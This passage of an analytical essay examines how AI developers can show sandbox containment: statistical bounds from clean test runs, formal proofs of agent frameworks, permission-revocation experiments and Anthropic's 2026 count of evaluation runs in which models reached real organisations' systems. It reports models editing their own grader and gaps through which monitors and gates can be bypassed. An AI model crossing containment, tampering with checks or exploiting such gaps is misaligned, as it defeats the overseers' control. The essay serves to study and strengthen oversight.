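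Testers have to measure q₁, and Kaur proposes doing so on a reference model known to have the capability. For containment, the equivalent would be a sandbox with a known gap. This is a more demanding control than sending a deliberate message to a canary, because it tests whether the whole campaign would find a gap and not only whether the instrument would record a crossing. Even with this control, testers can measure only how often they find the kinds of gaps they thought of. The gaps that matter most may be ones nobody thought of, and this problem seems hard to remove.

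The unit of counting also changes, because a hundred attempts by one expert, each informed by the last, count as one campaign rather than a hundred trials. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each attempt as a trial.

### A million runs without a crossing

Exact zero and a rate come together when a developer asks for a good chance of no crossings over a fixed number of future runs. Suppose the developer plans a million runs and wants a 95% chance that all of them will be clean. The crossing rate p must then satisfy

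(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.95, and therefore p ≈ 0.0513/1,000,000 ≈ 5 in 100 million.

By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3.0/p independent runs, or about 58 million, to show with 95% confidence from clean tests alone that the rate is no higher than p. At three hours each, these runs would take about 20,000 years of machine time. A single crossing would raise the requirement to about 92 million runs, because the upper bound for the same number of runs is higher after one event.

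The ratio of 58 clean tests per future run does not change with scale, so 1,000 clean tests support the same kind of claim about only the next 17 runs.

This calculation is cautious twice over because it requires a 95% chance of success at the worst rate that a 95% bound allows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this kind of use. If we instead treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and average over the rates that remain plausible, about 19 million clean runs are enough. That prior is open to dispute, but 19 million is still far more runs than in any test series in the studies discussed so far.

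Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that testing usually could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that some applications demanded, and that combining it with other kinds of evidence helped but was still not enough.

A later proposal starts from the possibility that the software has no relevant faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of surviving n independent uses without failure as

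f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n,

where f is the probability that the software is free of faults and q is its failure rate if it is not. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. For a sandbox with a 95% probability of having no gap, the chance of a million clean runs is at least 95%, whatever q is.

Justifying f is then the hard part. Suppose an assessor starts at f = 50%. If any gap would cause crossings in 1% of runs, a thousand clean runs raise f to more than 99.99%. If it would cause one crossing in a million runs, the same series raises f by less than a tenth of a percentage point. High confidence that there is no gap must therefore come mainly from examining the design and the code. Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works this way.

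They also describe building up confidence in stages. Flight tests might provide only about a thousand flights, far fewer than an aircraft type makes in its lifetime, but certifiers initially need confidence only that a small fleet will be safe for its first few months. The flights in those months then provide evidence about the next period. A developer could also release an agent in stages. But the method assumes that the system stays the same while the evidence accumulates, and AI developers replace their models much faster than airlines replace aircraft.

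A single confirmed crossing removes the first term, because it shows that the sandbox had a gap. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some cautious starting assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure restores the required confidence.

### Building a rare event from commoner steps

Some researchers try to estimate low rates by testing the stages of an event separately. If an agent had to get past four barriers in turn to cause a crossing, and had a 10% chance at each, it would succeed in one attempt out of 10,000. A few dozen tests of each barrier would give a better estimate of that rate than a few hundred tests of all four together.

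Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such tests show about a campaign of many attempts. They reanalyse a published evaluation in which a model attempted each of a task's four stages ten times, from the start of that stage, and failed every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, the forty clean results show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% over 185 further attempts, counted stage by stage. If the agent keeps its progress, they show this for only 10. Babcock and colleagues listed a full reset between sandbox runs as a requirement, and this result makes it part of the statistical argument as well.

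The argument fails if the stages share a hidden cause. Suppose that two barriers both give way whenever some condition holds, that the condition holds in 1% of campaigns, and that neither gives way otherwise. The agent then gets past both in 1% of campaigns, while multiplying the two failure rates would give 1 in 10,000. Tests of each barrier in fresh campaigns would show a 1% failure rate whether or not the barriers fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of success at every stage stays within a limit whatever has happened before, and they say that the tests do not check this assumption. They also assume that no route avoids the stages, which is often the point in dispute for a sandbox.

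*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies the probabilities of more common steps, using a score that measures how close each sample came to the event. A canary provides no such score because it records only whether there was a contact.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to a much larger one. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in the larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method can warn of failures that have not yet occurred, which a clean count cannot. But in most of their experiments, they could calculate the probability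 of a harmful answer from the model's output probabilities. A crossing also depends on how the sandbox responds, so testers would probably have to estimate its probability from repeated runs, and if all of those were clean, they would have little to extrapolate from.

### What counts as an independent trial

All of these numbers refer to independent trials, and published test series often contain far fewer independent trials than runs. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company, with four runs on each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call in a message. Counting each task as one trial gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the rate of violations. Counting each run as a trial gives 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic.

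The task-based figure is valid however closely the four runs of a task resemble each other, provided the tasks are independent. The share of runs with a violation cannot exceed the share of tasks with at least one, so an upper bound on the share of tasks is also an upper bound on the share of runs.

Statisticians often look for a figure between the number of runs and the number of tasks. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. For Huang's data the result is 456 if ρ is 0, 240 if it is 0.3, and 114 if it is 1. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and should not go into the exact formula for the upper bound. A more basic problem is that ρ can't be estimated from a clean series, because every run had the same outcome. Unless the developer has other evidence about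 the correlation, the bound based on the number of tasks is the better one to report.

Even then, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Huang distinguishes three claims: that a rule holds in every run, that it held throughout a named set of tests, and that the probability of a violation is below a limit for a named distribution of tasks. The clean count establishes only that the agent kept the rule in this set of tests, because nobody has shown that the 114 tasks represent a deployed agent's work.

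Huang also counts how often each rule applied. The agent broke a rule against restoring phone lines whose contracts had ended in 30 runs, which is 7% of all 456 runs but 94% of the 32 runs in which the rule applied. Containment testers face the same choice of denominator when most of their tasks give an agent no occasion to approach the boundary.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, show how much the choice of what to count can matter in a clean series. They tested whether cutting off network access during grading would make graders reject AI-written code they had previously accepted. None of the 281 pieces of code lost its approval. But for 222 of them, the restricted and unrestricted settings were identical, so those tests could not have revealed a problem. The other 59 pieces belonged to 25 tasks, which gives an upper bound on the rejection rate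 of 4.95% when counting pieces of code, or 11.29% when counting tasks. Counting all 281 pieces would have given a bound of about 1.1%. Ding and colleagues calculate that a bound of 3% would require 99 independent units, and their whole pool contained only 91 tasks of the relevant kind.

Tests can resemble one another much more closely. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) tested a software gate that checks whether an agent's action still matches an earlier approval. The gate allowed none of the 1,360 actions that it should have stopped. Wang had produced these from 68 templates by adapting each to four subject areas and repeating each version five times with new identifiers. Wang reports a 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.28% but calls it only descriptive because the inputs are so closely related. Counting templates instead of actions would give an upper bound of 4.3%, but even that would assume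 that the 68 templates were a random sample of possible attacks, whereas one project wrote the templates, the expected answers and the gate.

In Wang's tests, versions of the policy with one group of checks removed wrongly allowed 80, 140 or 240 of the same 1,360 inputs, so the test set can detect those omissions. The clean result is therefore good evidence that the full gate performs the checks, but poor evidence about how often it would fail in use.

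### Setting the tolerance first

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested how often a method for detecting faults in a simulated decision system would report a fault in a component that had none. Before the final test, they chose the component as the unit to count and set a limit of 20% for the upper bound on the false-report rate at 95% confidence. The method raised no false reports in 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%, so it passed.

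Zhu and Chang's full experiment included nearly 3.5 million simulated episodes, but they counted components because episodes from the same component are not independent. They reported that four of the 24 components produced too little data to assess, so the result does not cover those four.

Moutesidis's confirmatory study had the same count but set no tolerance. If Moutesidis had chosen a tolerance of 15% after seeing the data, it would have meant very little, because anyone can pick a limit just above a bound they already know. A 20% tolerance would be far too lenient for most sandboxes, but readers can see that and object.

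A fixed tolerance also tells a developer in advance how many trials to run. *SafeRestore* (2026), which concerns the restoration of industrial images, includes a table of the smallest samples whose 95% upper bound stays within a given tolerance:

| Tolerance | No events | One event | Two events | Three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |

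Zhu and Chang had 20 components, so a single false report would have left their sample too small, since one event requires at least 22. A developer who expects an occasional crossing should use a later column to plan the number of tests.

The number of series also needs to be set in advance. A sandbox with a true crossing rate of 20% has a 4.4% chance of completing 14 runs without a crossing. If its developer discards each failed series and starts again, the chance of getting at least one clean series in five is about 20%. Starting again is reasonable after a genuine repair, but the report must still include the failed series.

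A rule that allows no events in a fixed number of runs is a statistical criterion, though it can look exact. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) required robot skills to complete an exam of 100 simulated episodes without a safety abort. On their hardest task, every attempt to produce a skill failed the exam, with between 3 and 16 aborts. But a skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would still pass about 37% of the time. Bai and colleagues say that the exam limits the abort rate only to 3.6%, using a two-sided interval.

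## Zero as an exact requirement: a machine-checked proof and a revocation test

Passing an exam like the one Bai and colleagues set for robot skills shows only that the failure rate is below some limit. A developer who needs exactly zero can either prove that the software cannot produce an unpermitted effect, whatever the AI does, or narrow the claim to a fixed list of actions in a fixed period and check every one.

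### A proof that covers every action

In most agents, a language model produces text, and conventional software called an agentic framework turns that text into an action, such as reading a file or calling a tool. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves something about the framework rather than the model. The framework is ordinary code, so ordinary methods of proof apply to it. The paper's example is PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines whose main loop passes control from one step of a task to the next.

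They represent the AI as a procedure with no content, known as a havoc oracle, which may return any action the framework accepts, at any time. This model leaves out the AI's training, goals and abilities, so any conclusion drawn from it applies to a brilliant and hostile AI as well as to a harmless one. The framework's interface allows four kinds of action.

Moon and Varshney then describe the framework as a state machine. In state s, it receives an action a, emits an event e and moves to state s′. The event represents an effect at the boundary, or no effect if the framework rejects the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines which steps are acceptable. Under the PocketFlow policy, the agent may read only paths inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on a list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

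There are two such machines. The abstract machine is a short specification of safe behaviour at the boundary, and the concrete machine models how the framework operates. The argument needs four facts about them:

1. Every step of the abstract machine satisfies the abstract policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two machines start in matching states.
3. Whenever their states match and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states match too.
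4. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

The conclusion follows by induction on the number of actions. The machines match at the start, and by the third fact they still match after each step. Every abstract step is safe by the first fact, so every concrete step is safe by the fourth. Therefore, no sequence of actions, of any length, can make the concrete machine emit an event that violates the policy.

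Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks all of this for PocketFlow and then translates the verified program into Python. Moon and Varshney used Anthropic's Claude models to write the specification, the model of the framework and the proof. Dafny rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so Claude's involvement is less of a concern. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through their two example agents.

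This result is zero for runs of any length, whereas a clean series of tests gives only an upper bound. It still holds if the model changes, because the proof covers every action a new model could send through the same interface. But a change to the framework requires a new proof.

### What could still refute the claim

The proof covers only the framework. Beneath it are the sandbox, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the hardware, which Moon and Varshney describe as audited, meaning inspected and tested, rather than formally verified. As an example of what audits can miss, they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026 after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

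Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to a deployed system only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. Dafny cannot check it because it concerns the deployed machine and everything connected to it. If the agent repairing the accounting program can open a network connection without going through the framework, effect exclusivity is false and the proof does not cover that connection.

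Effect exclusivity can also hold without being much use. Suppose one of the accepted actions is "run this command". Every effect of the command then formally passes through the interface, but a policy that only checks whether commands are allowed does not limit what they do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that such an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", and they recommend narrow interfaces. Coding agents usually need to run commands, so this seems to be the main obstacle to using the method where containment is hardest.

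The policy itself may be wrong. The published PocketFlow lemma proves that each path the agent reads begins with the workspace's root path, but not that the file the operating system then opens is in the workspace.

A policy can also be true only because it has nothing to check. One of the two example agents looks up documents and may read only those on a list. The template for writing policies had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model drafting the policy could not see the agent's code, it put document reads in the tool-call field, and the proof then showed that every document the agent read was on the list. When the model could see the code, it left the field blank because document reads did not fit there. The policy "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls.

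Dafny accepted both versions, and three additional checks passed. Two of these checks deliberately damage the proof and require Dafny to reject the result. The empty policy is the logical equivalent of an empty log from a crashed logger. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each safety condition applies to at least one reachable case, which would do for a proof roughly what a positive control does for a canary.

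Finally, the model may not match the code. The theorem covers the concrete state machine, not the running Python program, and the state machine leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and several processes running at once. Moon and Varshney also have to trust Dafny's translation into Python and a small piece of code that connects the AI to the verified loop. They ran the translated program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is reassuring, but the test was finite and the program under test produced the record.

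A confirmed crossing in a deployed PocketFlow agent would refute the containment claim without refuting the theorem. The crossing alone would not identify the faulty assumption, which is Duhem's difficulty again. But Moon and Varshney have written down what they trust, so an investigator would at least start with a short list.

### Withdrawing permission and counting what still happens

An exact claim about a real system can avoid most of these assumptions if it is small enough to check completely. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) test claims of this kind in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, which studies agents that reach files and databases through gateways, servers that check an agent's permission before passing its request on. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permission. To withdraw the permission, a central server sends a message to receivers, which forward the message to the gateways.

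Withdrawal empties the list of permitted effects from a given moment. Any effect that commits afterwards, meaning that the file or database permanently records it, is a violation. Liu and colleagues call a withdrawal complete for a fixed set of gateways G and a fixed observation window W only if

the issuer has recorded it, and for every gateway g in G: g has applied it, and no effect commits through g during W.

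Operators often see only earlier signs of progress, such as a receiver's acknowledgement or proof that it has stored the message. Liu and colleagues show that these signs cannot establish completion. Their argument compares two cases that are identical up to the point where the receivers store the message. In one, every gateway applies it. In the other, one gateway never gets it and a file appears that should not exist. Anyone who sees only the shared part must give the same verdict on both, so a verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second case.

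The experiments differ in what they establish. The simplest used a single host and 225 prepared calls, of which 112 would each create a file and 113 would each add a row to a database. With the permission active, all 225 took effect. This positive control showed that the calls worked and that the target services would record them. After a normal withdrawal of the permission, the gateways denied all 225 calls and nothing committed.

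After the receiver had stored the message, Liu and colleagues then broke the path that carried updates to the file gateway's policy engine. All 112 file calls took effect, while the database side denied all 113 of its calls. Once the researchers restored the path, no calls committed.

A larger experiment used the same calls on 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways and two receivers. The fault cut one receiver off from its four gateways but left everything else working. Liu and colleagues repeated the sequence of phases in 30 blocks, then set up the 16 machines again separately and repeated all 30 blocks.

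| Phase | One host: effects from 225 calls | 16 machines: effects from 6,750 calls, in each of two executions |
|---|---|---|
| Permission active | 225 | no such phase |
| Normal withdrawal | 0 | 0 |
| Message not delivered to some gateways | 112 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 30 blocks produced 112 effects, half of them files and half database rows, for a total of 3,360. The one-host test also produced 112, but those were all file calls. In every block, the cut-off receiver had acknowledged and stored the message.

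The failure share of 49.78% follows from the experimenters' decision to assign 112 of the 225 calls to the gateways they were going to cut off, so it does not estimate how often withdrawals fail. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat the identical blocks as 60 random samples. The experiment establishes the exact result that stored messages and continuing effects can coexist, and one block would have been enough to show this.

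The larger experiment has a small gap, because it does not show that 113 of its calls could have taken effect. Each phase followed a withdrawal, so those calls never did. Both target services recorded effects from the other 112 calls, which shows that the instruments worked. The one-host test provides the evidence that the 113 could have taken effect.

### An agent that chooses its own calls

The prepared calls stay the same after a refusal, but an agent might change what it does next. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing agent, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on ten tasks from the published benchmark MCPMark. Each task ran twice under each of three conditions: permission active, normal withdrawal, and non-delivery. In the last two, the permission ended after the agent's first tool call and before the agent saw the result.

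After a normal withdrawal, 17 of the 20 runs made a total of 31 further calls. The gateways denied them all, and nothing committed. The other three stopped after the first call. Liu and colleagues label them "no exposure" because a run without a later call doesn't test whether the withdrawal worked. Zero violations in 17 runs would be weak evidence about a rate, since it is compatible with violations in up to 16% of runs even if all 17 were independent.

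When the revocation was not delivered, 18 of the 20 runs made further calls, and all 344 of these calls reached the target services. The services recorded 145 effects across 16 of those runs, 66 on files and 79 in databases. The other two runs changed nothing. In two separate recovery runs, the gateways denied all eight later calls.

Any one of those 145 effects would refute the claim that nothing commits after withdrawal. An estimate of the rate should use 16 of 20 runs, because effects within a run are not separate trials, and should state that the experimenters caused the fault. Comparing 344 calls with 31 is risky because an agent that keeps meeting refusals tends to stop earlier. Only four of the 60 runs passed the benchmark's own check, so the results are about attempts and their effects, and are weak evidence about competent agents.

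### Why the target does the counting

In all these experiments, effects are counted from the files and databases, not from the gateways' replies. A reply shows only what the gateway decided, and a gateway with an outdated permission is the component in doubt. The live agent had 344 allowed calls but produced 145 effects, so counting allowed calls would have given more than twice as many changes as occurred. Relying on logged denials could miss a change that got through anyway.

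Which calls to count still depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues count changes of state, so they don't count a call that only reads a file. If the claim were that the agent has no contact with the services after withdrawal, each of the 344 calls would refute it. That claim would probably matter more for confidential files.

A late receipt raises a related problem. Suppose a file appears at 10:03 and the gateway confirms at 10:05 that it has applied the withdrawal. The file still violates the claim, which covered the whole window, although the receipt is genuine and is a reason to expect no further effects. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that keeps the verdict "violated" here while recording that the withdrawal has since reached the gateway. The monitor also blocks changes to the list of gateways, the list of calls or the window once the test has begun, which enforces Popper's rule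 against rescuing a claim after the fact.

If evidence is missing, the monitor returns "indeterminate", just as a run without a working instrument counts as unmeasured. Liu and colleagues compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed withdrawal. A rule that accepted a stored message as completion was wrong in seven cases. A rule that accepted receipts from every gateway as completion was wrong in five, and the full monitor was wrong in none. Liu and colleagues designed the cases and made the comparison afterwards, so these results show what errors can occur but don't estimate how common they are.

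The verdict covers only registered gateways. If an agent can reach the database through an unregistered gateway, the monitor can report completion while effects continue. Effect exclusivity has the same weakness, because both methods depend on someone having found all the routes.

### When zero is true by definition

An exact claim can also become impossible to refute, which makes it worthless. Suppose an operator installs a gate that approves or rejects each action, defines "permitted" as "whatever the gate admits", and reports zero unpermitted actions. No observation could contradict this report, because even the deletion of a customer database would count as permitted if the gate approved it.

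Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, recognise this problem in their own field and call such containment "true by definition". Their system avoids it by separating what an action does from what the gate's verifier concludes about it. Let ℓ be the operator's fixed limit on authority, A(π) the verifier's assessment of what a program π could do, and eff(τ) what actually happens when the program runs. The gate admits π only if A(π) is within ℓ, so it is trivial that every admitted program has an assessment within ℓ. The substantive claim is that every actual effect is also within ℓ, which can be false if the verifier underestimates a program.

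Their main theorem limits the probability of at least one excess effect in a run with n checks:

P(some effect exceeds ℓ) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

Here δ_A(n) is the probability that the verifier underestimates an effect at least once, δ_impl the probability that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash the probability that someone substitutes a different policy without detection. If the agent's learned parts cannot alter the gate or the limit, as the theorem assumes, the bound holds however badly the agent has learned its own rules. But the bound is zero only if all three terms are zero, and δ_A(n) can grow with n. For a verifier that errs once in a million checks, δ_A(n) could be as high as 1% over 10,000 checks.

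In their experiments, two small open-weight models worked on software tasks. Without the gate, the models edited the file that graded them in 27% and 31% of runs. With the gate, they executed no forbidden effects in any run. Qin and colleagues describe this zero as "entailed by the gate rather than estimated". That is correct if the verifier judged every action in those runs correctly, but showing that it did requires evidence other than the gate's own decisions. Qin and colleagues do not assume that δ_A is zero, and they say that the problem of building a sound verifier for arbitrary commands and scripts is still unsolved.

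Moon and Varshney guarded against a similar circularity. In their standard procedure, the language model that drafted the safety property had no access to the framework's code, so it could not define safe behavior as whatever the code already did. Liu and colleagues avoided the circularity by having the target services count the effects. In both cases, the definition of a violation does not depend on the decisions of the component under test.

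### A program that passes at every tested length

A finite test may be unable to settle an exact claim about an unlimited future, even with a sound definition and a perfect instrument. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

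Pérez-Acle ran this program for 10 steps, 100 steps and so on up to a million, by which point it had checked every even number up to 2,000,004. The program passed every time. A control program used the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the same test caught it at step 1,001. The test could therefore detect a violation within its time limit, but not one that would occur later.

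Mathematicians have checked the Goldbach conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10^18, and *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (November 2026) lists it as unresolved. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh announced a proof that same month in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026). The proof has no machine-checked version, and it invalidly uses induction on single numbers to establish a statement about long-run growth. The conjecture's status could still change quickly. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

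A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify this program, but the general obstacle would remain. By Pérez-Acle's theorem, no checking method that backs its approvals with finite, machine-verifiable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

The proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any computation M, one can write a program that runs M internally and performs the forbidden action if M stops. This program is safe exactly if M never stops, so a method that certified all safe programs would produce a certificate whenever M runs forever. Running M while searching for that certificate would then settle, for every M, whether it stops, because either M would stop or the search would succeed. This contradicts Turing's result.

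If a program performs the forbidden action, however, it does so at some definite step, and running it to that step confirms the violation. Popper's asymmetry therefore also holds as a theorem about programs.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given method fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the method never approves unsafe programs, it cannot approve this one, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the method's checker.

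A time limit makes the question answerable, because a tester can run the program for T steps and see whether it misbehaves. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can do much better, because some programs force it to take roughly T steps. This gives developers another reason to state a time period in a containment claim.

The practical importance of this is less clear. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The obstacle is therefore rare in random programs, although it always occurs in programs written to exploit it. An agent's code is neither random nor written for that purpose, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed agents fail in this way.

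None of this contradicts Moon and Varshney, whose framework checks each action as it arrives rather than trying to predict what the AI will do. An action that violates the policy has no effect. The Goldbach program would be harmless behind such a layer whether or not the conjecture is true, provided the forbidden action has no other route out.

### What each kind of evidence licenses

Suppose the developer of the accounting agent has a proof about the framework, an exact revocation test, and 100 clean, independent and measured runs. Each supports a different claim in the report, and a boundary crossing next month would affect each one differently.

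| Evidence | What the developer may conclude | If a crossing occurs next month |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | No sequence of actions makes the modelled framework violate the stated policy. The deployed agent complies too if effect exclusivity holds and the model matches the code. | The theorem stands. If the crossing violates the policy, the claim about the deployed agent is false, and at least one assumption has failed. |
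| Exact test | None of the listed calls took effect through the listed gateways during the window. | The result stands, because the crossing was outside the window. |
| Rate bound | On tasks like those tested, the crossing rate is below 3% at 95% confidence. | The bound rises to about 4.6% if the crossing came in the very next run. |

Only the proof covers every future action, and it relies on assumptions about the deployed system that the proof checker cannot verify. The exact test needs fewer assumptions but guarantees nothing about the next call. The rate bound applies to future runs but does not rule out crossings.

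A developer can use one kind of evidence to check the assumptions behind another. The assumption of effect exclusivity, for example, implies that blocking every action at the interface stops every external effect. A tester can block every action, let the agent run, and count effects at the targets. A single effect would refute the assumption. A count of zero would support it only for the routes the agent tried and the targets the tester watched.

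## Anthropic's counts of the same failure, July to September 2026

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on an unchecked assumption of this kind. The company asked its models to attack fictional organisations as an exercise and told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left some test environments connected, and in several runs the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which nobody noticed for months. Anthropic counted the cases in July, discovered in August that its search had missed some records, and published a new count in September.

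### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and found three incidents in six runs. Each incident affected a different organisation, and one took place over four runs of the same exercise.

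Six in 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. Anthropic selected runs with possible internet access because those were worth searching, not to measure how often Claude crosses the boundary of a test environment. "Could have obtained" might cover both runs with an open connection and runs for which nobody had yet ruled one out. If only 2,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be 0.3%, about 70 times higher. The same difficulty about which runs to count arose with Huang's telephone agent.

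Other people also tend to drop the qualifier when they repeat the number. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* gives it as "more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives it as "141,006 test sessions". Readers of either article could reasonably assume the figure covers all of Anthropic's tests, or a random sample of them.

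The numerator is also narrow, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into somebody else's systems. In an environment that is supposed to be offline, any contact with the internet is a crossing, even a harmless visit to a public web page. Anthropic's July post has no count of runs that reached the internet but went no further, so the number of crossings could be far higher than six.

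The six runs were also not independent. Four came from one exercise, and all six took place in environments from one outside supplier. If we treated the 141,006 runs as independent trials anyway, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.008%. But a developer planning more tests would want to know how likely somebody is to misconfigure the next environment, and the number of runs is almost no help in estimating that.

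The conditions were also unusual, because Anthropic had removed the safeguards that ship with its public models and the task in every run was to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the count can't confirm this because it includes no such use.

Axios corrected its article to note that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape", since the connection was already open. An operator needs to know whether the connection was already open to decide what to repair. This doesn't affect whether the containment claim was true, because the effects occurred outside the sandbox either way.

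### A fault that several developers shared

The supplier was Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also been working in an Irregular environment that was meant to be offline, that a misconfiguration had again left the internet accessible, and that a real website was affected. Irregular paused the tests and began an audit, and it plans a white paper on running such tests safely. According to OpenAI, Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other laboratories that used the same testing environment.

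The two developers' reports of the same kind of failure, made within a week of each other, are closer to one piece of evidence about a supplier than to two independent pieces of evidence about AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI can each count only their own runs, so neither can calculate how often these environments let a model out. Irregular could, if it knows how many runs of all its customers' models took place in environments with an open connection.

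### The transcripts that the first search missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts (records of what a model wrote, did and received during a run) to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found a set that its July search had missed, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

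Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. It also described the original 141,000 transcripts as those "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The July description omitted "we believed", so it reads as though the 141,006 runs were all the runs with possible access, when they were the ones Anthropic had identified.

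Anthropic says the gap arose because the July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Going by that account, the review missed the January transcript because the search did not find it, not because someone read it and judged it harmless.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

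Dividing the number of failures by the number of records gives very different results depending on the date:

| Failures | Records searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

Between July and September, Anthropic learned of one more failure, but the apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold. Most of the added records come from settings where nobody had suggested that a model could reach the internet, and one run can leave several transcripts if it starts subagents. Dividing seven by 141,006 would also be wrong, because the seventh run was not among the 141,006. Anthropic does not present any of these figures as a rate, and it seems best not to calculate one from them.

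### Four found out of four

How much the September scan adds depends on its sensitivity, the share of real incidents that it would find. The most direct evidence Anthropic gives is that the scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. If s is the probability of finding any one incident, and the incidents are independent, the probability of finding all four is s^4. Setting this to 5%, as in the calculation for clean runs, gives the lower bound on s at 95% confidence:

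s^4 = 0.05, and therefore s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%.

A scan that overlooks half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time.

| Known incidents, all found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Counting runs instead of incidents would give seven out of seven and a lower bound of 65%. But four of those runs were attacks on the same target in the same exercise, and a scan that detects one of them will probably detect the others.

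Even 47% is too high if the people who designed the scan had the four incidents in mind. Anthropic broadened its search after it found the fourth, so its staff knew what all four looked like. Anyone can adjust a search until it flags four particular transcripts, and flagging them is then weak evidence that it would find a fifth. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone did this on purpose, but knowing the examples is enough to weaken the test.

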